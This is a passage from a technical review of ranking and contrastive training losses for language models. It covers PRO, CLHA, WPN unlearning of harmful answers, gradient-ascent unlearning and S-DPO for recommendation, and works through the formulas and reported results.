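ROUGE becomes less useful as the candidates improve. Wang, Lin and Kao (2026), in *SCURank*, used BRIO's loss to train a small summarizer on summaries written by large language models. They tested it on 54 CNN/DailyMail articles with newly written human references. When the nine candidates for each article came from a single model, ordering them by ROUGE gave a ROUGE-1 score of 43.3, compared with 42.3 for training on the reference summaries alone. When the candidates came from nine different models, ordering them by ROUGE gave 43.2, while leaving them unranked or ranking them with GPT-4o mini gave 43.8.

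The order that worked best, at 44.8, came from a method that splits each summary into single facts and gives more credit to facts that many candidates include. Like BRIDO, it relies on agreement among candidates. The differences are small for a test on so few articles, and unranked training did better on BLEURT, a learned measure of meaning, at 53.3 compared with 51.7. In the same test, GPT-4o scored 41.2 on ROUGE-1, below every small model trained to imitate large ones. A ROUGE record from 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how good BRIO's summaries would look today.

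### PRO's repeated comparisons

Open-ended questions often have no reference to compute ROUGE against, so PRO uses human preferences instead. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a ranking of several responses to one prompt. The loss compares the best response with all the rest, then drops it and compares the second-best with those below it, and so on until one response remains. The score s of a response is its average log-probability per token, which is BRIO's score with α = 1. PRO uses no reference model.

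For four responses, numbered from best to worst, the loss is

L = L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + 0.45 × cross-entropy of response 1

L_1 = −log [exp(s_1/T_11) / (exp(s_1/T_11) + exp(s_2/T_12) + exp(s_3/T_13) + exp(s_4/T_14))]

L_2 = −log [exp(s_2/T_22) / (exp(s_2/T_22) + exp(s_3/T_23) + exp(s_4/T_24))]

L_3 = −log [exp(s_3/T_33) / (exp(s_3/T_33) + exp(s_4/T_34))]

The T's are temperatures. If they all equal 1, L_1 is Sohn's joint form, and the three comparison losses sum to the negative log-probability of the ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. The last term is the ordinary maximum-likelihood loss on the best response. Its weight is 0.05 × (n − 1)² for n responses, so it grows from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for a ranking of five.

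Suppose people rank the egg responses as in the table below, and the model gives them the scores shown. The repetitive response has the highest score because each repeat is easy to predict, which is a weakness of averaging over tokens. The other columns show how hard each comparison pushes on each score, with all temperatures at 1:

| Response | Score | L_1 | L_2 | L_3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
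| Ten minutes | −1.0 | +0.75 | – | – | +0.75 |
| Three minutes | −0.8 | −0.30 | +0.60 | – | +0.30 |
| Boil it, boil it | −0.6 | −0.37 | −0.48 | +0.20 | −0.65 |
| Microwave it | −2.0 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.41 |

The first comparison alone would lower the score of the three-minute response. The second raises it by more, because that response ranks above two others but scores lower than one of them, the repetitive one. As with CoNT, comparing the negatives with each other counteracts the push to lower the scores of the better ones. Here it also makes the model more likely to recommend a runny egg, at least until the scores put the responses in the right order.

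### The reward-dependent temperatures

With all temperatures at 1, a near-equal response and a terrible one get the same push if their scores are equal. Song and colleagues wanted to penalize the terrible one more. They took each response's reward R from a reward model and set

T_ki = 1 / (R_k − R_i)

T_kk = the smallest T_ki in the same comparison

Dividing by the temperature multiplies each negative's score by its reward gap. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes this as scaling the probability gap between responses according to their difference in reward. But the formula does not always work as intended, because the scores are averages of log-probabilities and so are always negative. Multiplying a negative number by a large gap makes it more negative, which reduces that response's share of the softmax. In one comparison, the push on a negative with score s and reward gap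 g is proportional to

g × exp(s × g)

This rises with the gap g only until g = 1/|s| and then falls. If two negatives both score −1 and have gaps of 1 and 5, the one with the smaller gap gets a push about 11 times as large, even though the other is much worse.

The temperatures have another effect when there are at least three responses. They multiply the push on the preferred response by the largest gap in the comparison, but multiply the push on each negative by that negative's own gap, which is usually smaller. Each comparison therefore raises the preferred response by more than it lowers all the negatives combined, which resembles maximum-likelihood training. With only two responses there is a single gap, so the effect disappears.

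### PRO on human preferences

The experiments used HH-RLHF, about 160,000 conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023, on these pairs. They also made rankings of three by adding a response from Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, or from ChatGPT. A reward model then put each ranking in order, so the longer rankings reflect its judgment as well as people's. A different reward model scored the results from 0 to 100:

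| Training method | Pairs | Three, with Alpaca | Three, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood on the best response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RRHF (pairwise ranking loss) | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO was ahead on two of the three datasets, and DPO was slightly ahead on the other. PRO's lead over RRHF shows little about how joint and pairwise losses compare, since the two methods also differ in other ways. Adding ChatGPT's response as a third raised the score of plain maximum likelihood training by 15.0 points and PRO's by 12.6, so most of the gain did not come from ranking. The third response is often the new best one, and Pan and colleagues likewise found that better preferred responses matter more than better negatives.

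Three annotators compared PRO's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset and judged PRO's better in 22.5% of comparisons, worse in 21.25% and equal in the rest. There were probably about 80 comparisons, since these percentages match 18 wins and 17 losses. GPT-4 favored PRO more, judging its responses better in 55% of comparisons and worse in 41%. Neither test compared PRO with DPO or any other training method.

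Song and colleagues also removed parts of the loss. The figures are reward scores, with BLEU in parentheses as a rough check on the text:

| Version of PRO | Pairs | Three, with Alpaca | Three, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55.35 (21.54) | 58.72 (22.11) | 67.97 (23.07) |
| First comparison only | – | 58.11 (21.10) | 67.75 (22.80) |
| No temperatures | 55.04 (21.41) | 58.40 (21.34) | 68.40 (22.98) |
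| No supervised term | 53.25 (9.85) | 59.71 (18.29) | 67.84 (21.84) |
| Neither of these two | 46.17 (5.14) | 32.33 (2.05) | 43.16 (6.25) |

PRO differs from the joint form mainly in its repeated comparisons, which added only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Song and colleagues tested the effect of these comparisons only on rankings of three, which have just one extra, so longer rankings might gain more.

Removing both the temperatures and the supervised term ruined the model, while removing either one did much less damage. Song and colleagues think the temperatures protect negatives that are nearly as good as the preferred response. The extra push on the preferred response is a likelier explanation. That push exists only with three or more responses, and without the supervised term, BLEU fell by more than half on pairs but far less on rankings of three.

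### Longer rankings

Song and colleagues also extended the rankings to five responses. Longer rankings generally gave higher reward scores. Each extra ChatGPT response helped, but a second or third from Alpaca added little. In rankings of four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. Adding one each from Curie, Alpaca and ChatGPT worked nearly as well as adding three from ChatGPT.

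The Curie result is the best evidence here that negatives contribute something, and it suggests that their variety matters more than their quality. The general trend is harder to interpret because a longer ranking is more likely to contain an excellent response, and the supervised term, which trains the model on that response, also gets more weight as the ranking grows. An experiment would have to keep the best response and this weight fixed to isolate the effect of the negatives.

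Song and colleagues also tested adding a response from the model being trained. This lowered the reward score by 1.2 points on pairs and by 1.3 on rankings that included Alpaca's responses, but raised it by 0.4 on rankings that included ChatGPT's. CoNT and BRIO both gained from the model's own outputs, but they could compare those outputs with a human reference. PRO relied on a reward model to rank them, and Song and colleagues suspect that this model, with 1.4 billion parameters, was too small.

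### CLHA's objection

Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) object in *CLHA* that PRO treats every comparison the same way. PRO keeps widening the gap between two responses even when the better one is already far more probable, which they argue harms fluency. In their view, PRO's temperatures reshape the probabilities but never limit the gap.

PRO's push fades slowly as the gap widens because the scores are length-normalized. For a pair with temperatures of 1, the push is 0.5 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.05 only when the preferred response's score is 2.9 higher, meaning its tokens are on average 19 times as probable as those in the other response.

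CLHA uses BRIO's pairwise hinge loss, with the average log-probability as the score and a margin that grows with the difference in rank. (The published formula swaps the two scores, presumably by mistake.) CLHA also uses a reward model in two ways, which Fang and colleagues call rescoring. The hinge loss skips pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, and the supervised term skips preferred responses with a negative reward, such as one that answered a question about how to make an omelet by asking what the omelet should look like.

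Fang and colleagues used the same data, base model and reward scoring as PRO:

| Method | Pairs | Three, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PRO | 55.35 | 67.97 |
| CLHA | 57.72 | 68.30 |
| CLHA without rescoring | 55.48 | – |
| CLHA without margins | 56.69 | – |

Human judges also preferred CLHA to PRO when both had trained on pairs. But with two responses the difference in rank is always 1, so the margin is constant and the results on pairs are not evidence that varying it helps. Without rescoring, CLHA's lead over PRO shrinks from 2.37 points to 0.13, so nearly all of the advantage comes from using the reward model to filter the data. Skipping near-ties does treat pairs differently, in line with the objection, but the experiment removed both filters at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

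Only the rankings of three test the varying margins, and the lead there is 0.33 points. PRO without its temperatures, the most uniform version, scored 68.40 on the same data, slightly better than CLHA. The results do not support the claim about fluency either. BLEU on pairs rose from 21.85 to 22.22 when Fang and colleagues removed the margin, although BLEU is a poor measure of fluency.

A translation experiment in *Contrastive Preference Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests the objection more directly. It used the same repeated comparisons as PRO, with implicit rewards as scores, and ranked the reference first, followed by four of the model's own translations in order of BLEU. One version removed a negative from the softmax once its log-probability was far enough below that of the response it was compared with. This cut-off raised BLEU in all five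 tests, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Since nothing else changed, this is fair evidence that further widening the gap in pairs already in the right order does some harm, though not much.

The version with the cut-off also beat BRIO's hinge loss in all five tests, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. That comparison is less well controlled, because the two losses use different scores and He and colleagues chose the ranking loss's weight for their own method. They also trained with the repeated comparisons but without the cut-off or a maximum-likelihood term, and BLEU on German-English fell from 31.29 to 0.19. With the maximum-likelihood term but no cut-off, it was 31.37.

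## Replacing harmful answers with the N-pair loss in WPN

PRO and CLHA rank the responses to a prompt from best to worst. In *WPN*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort them into two groups, harmless and harmful, and train a language model to move from harmful responses to harmless ones. For the egg prompt, the harmful group would contain the advice to microwave an egg in its shell. Like CoNT, WPN compares embeddings, but it uses Sohn's joint form of the loss.

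### The model's own answer as the query

For each harmful prompt, the model writes an answer, and the training data supply one harmless answer as the positive and up to five harmful ones as the negatives. WPN scores each of these by the similarity between its embedding and that of the model's answer, and uses the joint form of the loss with a temperature. The query is therefore the model's own answer, rather than the prompt or input as in RankGen and CoNT.

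Suppose the model recommends the microwave. Its answer has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the ten-minute response, 0.7 to another answer that recommends the microwave, and 0.4 to one that recommends heating the egg in a sealed jar. With a temperature of 0.1, the loss is log(1 + e¹ + e⁻²) = 1.35. The other microwave answer accounts for about 95% of the total gradient with respect to the negatives' similarities.

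Chen and colleagues call the score a distance and list Euclidean distance as an option. Using Euclidean distance would reverse the training, because the loss falls when the harmless answer's score rises, so training would increase the distance from that answer. Their experiments used dot products and cosine similarity, which correctly give higher scores to more similar answers.

### Position-weighted pooling

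Like CoNT, WPN combines the hidden states of a text's tokens into one embedding, but it does not weight them equally. Each state reflects only the text up to its own token, so WPN gives later states more weight. For a text of S tokens, the weight on token i is

w_i = i / (1 + 2 + … + S)

For four tokens the sum is 10. The table compares these weights with two simpler methods, treating each word as a token:

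| | Boil | it | ten | minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position-weighted | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Last token only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues report that position weighting worked best on all six of their models and that using only the last token worked worst.

The weights seem less suited to changing what a model writes. The first few words often determine whether an answer gives instructions or refuses, but in a 100-token answer, the first ten tokens together get 1.1% of the weight and the last ten get 18.9%. The largest weight goes to the final hidden state, which the model uses only to predict what comes after the answer.

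### How the loss reaches the generator

Training requires calculating how a small change in the model's weights would change the loss. If the model's answer consists of sampled words, there is no gradient through the sampling, because a small change in the weights usually leaves a word as it was and occasionally swaps it for another. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they handle this.

The simplest possibility is that WPN treats the generated words as fixed and adjusts the hidden states the model computes for them. The model calculates its next-token logits from those states, so moving them would also change what it writes later. This fits an illustration in the paper, which shows the hidden states shifting towards harmless text before the model picks its words.

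Even so, the effect on the words would be indirect. WPN's loss has no term for the probability of the harmless answer, whereas CoNT keeps the usual cross-entropy loss alongside its contrastive one. The loss could also fall because the embeddings of the supplied answers move, unless training holds them fixed. With dot products, it could also fall because the embeddings get longer. Sohn penalized their length for this reason, but WPN mentions no such penalty.

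### Gradient ascent, the method to beat

WPN's baselines use gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the cross-entropy loss on harmful answers, making them less probable. Like unlikelihood training, gradient ascent doesn't specify what the model should write instead.

Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions with answers that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. To protect the model's other abilities, they added a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in an answer to an ordinary question, the penalty is

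sum over tokens of p_0 log(p_0 / p)

where p_0 is the original model's probability for a token and p the trained model's. It is zero when the two models agree.

On prompts outside the training set, this cut the rate of harmful answers from OPT-2.7B, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, from 52.5% to 4%. However, the models' responses to harmful prompts were mostly blank space or nonsense. Yao and colleagues accepted this because they assumed that developers had no good answers to train on. WPN has good answers to train on and is meant to produce readable replies.

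### The experiment

Chen and colleagues trained OPT and GPT-Neo, another family of open models, in sizes of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They took harmful questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and had other models, already trained for safety, write harmless answers for the 3,120 entries that had none. Each OPT and GPT-Neo model then answered the questions, and an automatic classifier labeled its answers as harmful or harmless. They trained each model on 500 prompts to which it had given a harmful answer.

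The main test used the same 500 prompts and the same classifier. Capability is the average accuracy on nine benchmarks of language, common sense and science. Each cell in the last three columns gives the percentage of harmless answers, then capability:

| Model | Original capability | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with KL penalty | WPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 42.7 | 67.7 / 31.5 | 68.6 / 36.9 | 89.5 / 40.1 |
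| OPT-1.3B | 51.5 | 70.0 / 38.9 | 84.4 / 44.6 | 95.8 / 48.7 |
| OPT-2.7B | 53.8 | 65.6 / 36.2 | 93.5 / 45.9 | 85.5 / 49.5 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 43.4 | 66.0 / 36.2 | 68.0 / 34.1 | 74.3 / 42.8 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 49.7 | 83.3 / 45.6 | 69.1 / 44.1 | 64.4 / 50.1 |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 52.3 | 70.5 / 35.7 | 71.4 / 43.0 | 64.4 / 52.3 |

(For GPT-Neo-1.3B with the KL penalty, the paper prints a capability of 48.1, but the nine scores behind it average 44.1.)

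WPN kept more capability than gradient ascent on every model, but gave the most harmless answers on only three of the six. It came last on harmlessness on the two larger GPT-Neo models. Chen and colleagues report an average capability loss below 2%, which is true across all six models, but the OPT models lost an average of 3.2 points and the GPT-Neo models almost nothing.

The two model families were also trained with different similarity scores. OPT used dot products with a temperature of 1, and GPT-Neo used cosine similarity with a temperature of 0.1. If the dot products produced a stronger push, that could explain why OPT changed more in both respects. No experiment used both scores on the same model.

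### Reading the harmlessness scores

The original models score 0% on the 500 prompts because each prompt was chosen for having drawn a harmful answer, and this exaggerates the improvement. On harmful prompts in general, the original OPT-1.3B gave harmless answers about half the time in tests by Yao and colleagues. If answers vary between attempts, the original models would also score above 0% on a second try. Rerunning them would have shown how much of GPT-Neo's 64.4% is due to training.

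Training with WPN also turned some harmless answers into harmful ones. GPT-Neo-1.3B gave harmful answers to 13.2% of the prompts it had answered harmlessly before training, compared with 1.9% for OPT-1.3B.

Memorizing the training prompts does not explain the good results, since WPN with OPT-1.3B reached 96.8% on the remaining prompts that had drawn harmful answers, slightly above its score on the training prompts. OPT-2.7B reached 83.1%, compared with 96.9% for gradient ascent with the KL penalty, and the GPT-Neo models scored between 62% and 69%. These prompts come from the same dataset as the training prompts, although Chen and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution test. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that similar methods, which unlearn from lists of harmful examples, still generalize poorly to unseen harmful questions.

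In a robustness test with prompts altered to defeat the training, the share of harmless answers ranged from 55.0% for GPT-Neo-1.3B to 95.1% for OPT-2.7B. Four of the six models scored higher than on the unaltered training prompts, so the attacks may have been weak or the prompts easier. The test did not include the baselines.

An answer labeled harmless can still be a poor one. One sample prompt asks where to get a poisonous snake to release at work. After WPN, OPT-1.3B suggested talking to the employer or a lawyer, then added that in the US "there is no law that prohibits you from doing so". The paper presents this as a success. The new answer is better than the original, which suggested Craigslist or a pet store, but it could still encourage someone to release the snake.

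### Harmlessness against capability

Chen and colleagues combined the two measures with a weight of 0.2 for harmlessness and 0.8 for capability. They say they gave harmlessness the smaller weight because its scores were much higher, so they chose the weights after seeing results. On OPT-2.7B, WPN scores 56.7 on the combined measure and gradient ascent with the KL penalty scores 55.4, but gradient ascent would score higher if the weight on harmlessness were above 0.31.

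WPN's lead in capability on that model also comes almost entirely from one benchmark, LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. WPN scored 57.8 on it, and gradient ascent with the penalty scored 28.7. On the other eight benchmarks, WPN averaged 48.5 and gradient ascent 48.0. Gradient ascent's collapse on LAMBADA is serious because that benchmark is the closest of the nine to ordinary text generation. But the scores suggest that gradient ascent damaged the model's writing far more than its ability to choose between given answers.

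The gradient ascent baseline may also have been undertrained on the smaller models, if it used the same settings as WPN. For OPT-1.3B, those settings amount to about 150 updates, counting each prompt as one example. Yao and colleagues trained that model with gradient ascent for 1,000 updates at ten times the learning rate, and it still gave harmful answers after about 200. For OPT-2.7B, WPN's settings give 750 updates at the same learning rate that Yao and colleagues used, and the baseline gave more harmless answers than WPN. However, undertraining does not fit the result on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where gradient ascent remained weak.

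### The missing comparisons

WPN trains on harmless answers that gradient ascent never uses, so the main results don't show how much of the difference comes from the loss and how much from the extra data. The obvious controls are ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 harmless answers and DPO on pairs made from the same data. Chen and colleagues tested neither, though DPO was already available. *GUARD* (2025) lists two versions of DPO among existing unlearning methods, one that uses a safe answer as the preferred response and one that uses only the dispreferred response.

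Other experiments suggest that these controls matter. When Yao and colleagues added a fixed refusal, "I can't assist it", to gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, the model stopped producing blank space, and harmful answers stayed at 3% on new prompts. Since the fixed refusal was enough to restore readable text, WPN's readable answers are not evidence that it needs a contrastive loss.

Even fine-tuning on unrelated text can make a model less harmful. In the same study, fine-tuning OPT-2.7B on books reduced its harmful answers to new prompts from 52.5% to 16%. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, got 16.5% by fine-tuning that model on ordinary questions and answers, with GPT-4 as the judge. If half of all prompts originally drew harmful answers, WPN's results for OPT-2.7B imply about 11% harmful answers overall, only a modest improvement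 on fine-tuning with books. The gap is much larger for OPT-1.3B, at about 3% with WPN compared with 34.5% with books. The book-trained models also gave worse answers to ordinary questions.

Supervised fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF itself left OPT-1.3B with 38% harmful answers, while the full reinforcement-learning procedure reduced this to 7.5%. WPN may therefore do better than supervised fine-tuning, but those runs did not use its 500 selected prompts. The missing comparison with DPO matters more, because DPO also learns from both good and bad answers and acts directly on their probabilities.

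Chen and colleagues argue, for much the same reasons as Sohn, that several harmful answers work better than one, but they did not test this by varying the number of answers.

### Whether the model has unlearned anything

Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of particular training data, judged against a model retrained from scratch without those data. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (He, Sarwar and colleagues, 2025) still uses this definition. Safety researchers later widened the term to cover removing harmful knowledge, as *UCD* (2025) describes.

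WPN does not clearly meet either definition. The harmful answers it trains on need not have been in the original training data, and no test checks whether the knowledge is gone. A model could stop recommending the microwave for eggs but still explain how to do it when asked in another way. Chen and colleagues say they want to weaken the link between harmful prompts and harmful answers without eradicating it. This goal is closer to safety training than to unlearning. Weakening the link may be enough for a chatbot, but it offers less protection for a model whose weights are public, since other people can train it further.

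In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tested how easily such training can bring knowledge back. They taught Llama models facts about invented authors, then removed some of those facts with SimNPO, a method that lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. Fine-tuning on 40 of the 400 removed examples restored more than half of the lost probability within 32 updates.

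### Later contrastive methods

Tang and Khanna then added a contrastive loss to SimNPO. It pulls the embedding of each question to be forgotten towards a paraphrase of the same question and pushes it away from 32 negatives, which are examples the model should remember. In WPN, the negatives are instead the material to get rid of. Average recovery during the retraining test fell from about 33% to 23% of the original gap, so the loss slowed relearning but did not prevent it.

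Other methods also work on a model's internal representations. He, Sarwar and colleagues push an example to be forgotten away from others with the same label and towards those with different labels. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) uses one triplet loss to move the representations of harmful text away from their original positions and another to keep those of benign text close to theirs.

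Changing the embeddings can still damage the text. At its default strength, the loss by Tang and Khanna made answers about forgotten authors highly repetitive. The most frequent four-word sequence made up 47% of all four-word sequences in an answer, compared with 6% for SimNPO alone. The model never refused to answer. A weaker setting kept the text about as coherent as before and retained most of the benefit.

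They also varied the number of negatives, the test that WPN lacks. Their score combines forgetting with the quality of other answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Negatives per question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.724 | 0.803 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.807 |

Almost all of the gain came from the first negative. The differences among the other settings were about as large as those between repeated runs. Choosing the eight most similar negatives gave 0.811, compared with 0.799 for the eight least similar. The joint form also had no consistent advantage. With SimNPO, a pairwise loss did better on the 8-billion-parameter model, while the joint form did slightly better on the 3-billion-parameter model.

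One reason may be that drawing a new random negative at each update still exposes the model to many negatives during training. The task is also simple, since any example worth keeping shows roughly which region of the embedding space to avoid. Harmful answers to the same prompt may differ in more useful ways, so this result does not rule out a benefit from WPN's five negatives.

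## Preference optimization with many negatives in S-DPO

Unlike WPN, DPO acts directly on the probabilities of responses, but it uses only one negative at a time. S-DPO (softmax direct preference optimization) keeps DPO's implicit rewards but compares the preferred response with several negatives at once. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to train language models to recommend books, films and musicians.

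### The probability that one response beats the rest

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to a full ranking by imagining that a person picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Each pick is a softmax over the remaining responses. If r_1 to r_n are the rewards of the responses from best to worst, the ranking has probability

product over k of exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + exp(r_{k+1}) + … + exp(r_n))

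Suppose exp(r) is 3 for the ten-minute egg response, 2 for the three-minute one and 1 for the microwave one. The probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. If the last two are swapped, the probability is 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Often the data reveal only which response is best. The probability of that is the sum over all rankings that start with it, here 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. There is no need to list the rankings, because the probabilities of all possible orders of the remaining responses add up to 1. Only the first factor survives, which is 3/6 in the example. The preferred response therefore beats an unordered set of negatives with probability

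exp(r_p) / (exp(r_p) + sum over i of exp(r_i))

### The S-DPO loss

Chen and colleagues replace each reward with the implicit reward. The term β log Z(x) cancels, as it does in DPO. With s_p and s_i as the implicit rewards of the preferred response and the negatives, they write the loss as

L = −log σ(−log(sum over i of exp(s_i − s_p)))

Let a stand for the sum. Since σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

σ(−log a) = 1/(1 + exp(log a)) = 1/(1 + a)

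L = −log(1/(1 + a)) = log(1 + sum over i of exp(s_i − s_p))

The S-DPO loss is Sohn's joint form with implicit rewards as scores. With one negative, it reduces to DPO. An appendix to the 2023 DPO paper had already extended DPO to complete rankings by putting implicit rewards into the whole Plackett-Luce product. S-DPO keeps only the first factor of that product, which suits data without a full ranking.

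### What extra negatives can change

At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the gradient term that raises the preferred response has a weight of 1/2 with one negative and 3/4 with three. S-DPO therefore puts more emphasis than DPO on raising the preferred response, which may counter DPO's tendency to let that response's probability fall. On music data, Chen and colleagues found that the implicit reward of the preferred item rose more, and more steadily, with S-DPO than with DPO.

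They also report that held-out loss fell faster and further. That comparison is less informative, because the loss starts at log 4 = 1.39 with three negatives and at log 2 = 0.69 with one.

S-DPO weights negatives according to their implicit rewards, which measure only how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. At the start of training, a wrong title with a probability of 30% therefore gets the same weight as one with a probability of 0.001%. The weights differ only after training has changed some probabilities more than others. Chen and colleagues say S-DPO concentrates on hard negatives, which they describe as the items the model is more likely to output, but a high probability alone does not give an item more weight.

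The theory of InfoNCE also implies a limit on what extra negatives can do. If the negatives are drawn independently at random, the loss has the same ideal solution with one negative as with fifteen, so the extra fourteen can only help training get closer to that solution.

### One chosen item and many ignored ones

Recommendation data fit this loss well. A user who picks one book from a list supplies a preferred item and many unranked negatives. Negatives are also easy to get, since any other title in the catalog will do, whereas a chatbot's negatives have to come from a person or a model. The drawback is that the user doesn't necessarily dislike an ignored book and may never have heard of it.

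Chen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt lists the items in a user's history and a set of candidates, and the model predicts the user's next choice by generating its title. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen titles with maximum likelihood, then used the fine-tuned model as the reference model for S-DPO with random negatives.

The data came from 943 users of MovieLens, 6,031 of Goodreads and 1,220 of Last.fm, with a tenth set aside for testing. In the test, the model had to find the correct item among 20 random others. The table gives the hit ratio, which is the percentage of cases in which it succeeded:

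| Method | Goodreads | LastFM | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three conventional recommenders | 41.7 | 26.2 | 38.6 |
| Llama-2-7B without training | 2.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| ChatRec (prompts GPT-4) | 33.1 | 37.7 | 20.0 |
| TALLRec (fine-tuned language model) | 49.8 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| LLaRA (also uses a conventional recommender's embeddings) | 52.9 | 45.1 | 47.4 |
| S-DPO | 66.1 | 66.3 | 52.6 |

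The untrained Llama model scored below chance partly because most of its answers did not name a candidate at all.

The 21-point lead over LLaRA on LastFM overstates the benefit of the loss. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the older LLaMA-7B with maximum likelihood alone and reached 59.8%. S-DPO with eight negatives raised this to 63.7%. The methods may also have been tested on different cases, since the percentages for TALLRec and LLaRA are consistent with a test set of 122 cases and those for S-DPO are not.

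### Three negatives in pairs or in one softmax

A better comparison gives DPO the same three negatives as S-DPO, as three separate pairs:

| Hit ratio (%) | Goodreads | LastFM | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one negative | 63.81 | 63.42 | 49.47 |
| DPO, three pairs | 66.28 | 64.13 | 49.47 |
| S-DPO, three negatives | 66.61 | 64.77 | 52.63 |

On Goodreads, nearly all the improvement came from adding negatives, and the joint form added only 0.33 points, or about two of the 600 test users. On MovieLens, the whole improvement came with the joint form, but that test has only about 95 users, so 3.16 points means three more correct answers. Such small differences are unreliable. In the main results, S-DPO scores 66.1% on Goodreads, half a point below the three-negative version in this comparison.

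More negatives helped S-DPO fairly consistently. Its hit ratio on LastFM kept rising as Chen and colleagues went from 1 negative to 15, the most their resources allowed. They also trained three other language models on LastFM and MovieLens, and going from 3 negatives to 8 improved five of the six model-dataset combinations and left the sixth unchanged.

With Mistral-7B on LastFM, however, the extra negatives only recovered what DPO had lost. Fine-tuning alone reached 78.3%. DPO lowered this to 74.2%, and S-DPO reached 76.8% with three negatives and 78.2% with eight. Chen and colleagues write that S-DPO consistently outperformed ordinary fine-tuning, but it did not in this case.

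The S-DPO experiments used a β of 1, ten times DPO's usual value, because low values reduced both the hit ratio and the share of answers that named a candidate.

### The cost of more negatives

Running DPO on K pairs requires scoring 2K texts, because the preferred item is scored K times and each negative once. S-DPO scores the preferred item only once, so it requires K + 1. With 15 negatives, that is 16 texts instead of 30. The saving doesn't depend on the joint form, though, since a pairwise loss could also compute each score once and reuse it.

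In recommendation, a long prompt and short titles make extra candidates cheaper still. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, point out that the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every candidate. They give the cost of attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, as proportional to

N² + c × N × M + c × M²

for a prompt of N tokens and c candidates of M tokens each. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and titles of 10, sixteen candidates cost only 14% more than two. A chatbot's responses are often longer than the prompt, so each extra negative would add much more to the cost.

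### Counting the same negative twice

Duplicate negatives increase the softmax loss without adding information. Suppose the ten-minute and three-minute egg responses have equal scores, so the preferred one has a probability of 1/2. If the dataset contains the three-minute response twice, the probability falls to 1/3 and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.10, although the model has not changed. As with repeated tokens in contrastive token learning, the second copy has the same effect as adding log 2 to the three-minute response's score.

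Paraphrases have almost the same effect. Suppose ten negatives recommend three minutes in different words, one recommends the microwave, and all have equal scores. The three-minute advice then gets ten times as much of the push as the microwave advice, which is more dangerous. The weights depend on how often a mistake appears in the data, regardless of how bad it is. Random titles from a large catalog seldom repeat, but several responses from one language model often do. CoNT's diverse beam search reduces this problem.

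The loss should count copies if the score is meant to measure how much more common a text is among preferred responses than among negatives, because repeated draws are evidence of how common the text is. If the score is meant to predict which response a person would choose, copies should make no difference.

### The noise behind the softmax

The softmax, as a model of choice, depends on an assumption about noise. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) examines this assumption for InfoNCE. In this model, each candidate's appeal is its score plus random noise, and the candidate with the highest appeal wins. If the noise is independent for each candidate and follows the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the chance of winning is exactly the softmax.

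Duplicate responses don't have independent noise, because someone who happens to dislike one copy will dislike the other. The preferred response should therefore still win half the time.

Erol and colleagues object to the shape of the noise instead. With many negatives, the winner depends mostly on the highest values, and extreme-value theory describes how the maximum of many random numbers behaves. The Gumbel distribution fits quantities with no upper limit and rapidly thinning tails. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and near such a limit another distribution, the Weibull, often fits better. The chance of winning is then proportional to

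(1 − s)^(−b)

where s is the similarity and b a positive constant. What counts under this rule is the remaining distance to 1. With b = 1, going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises a candidate's weight by 2%, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles it. A softmax with a temperature of 0.5 raises the weight by 2% in both cases.

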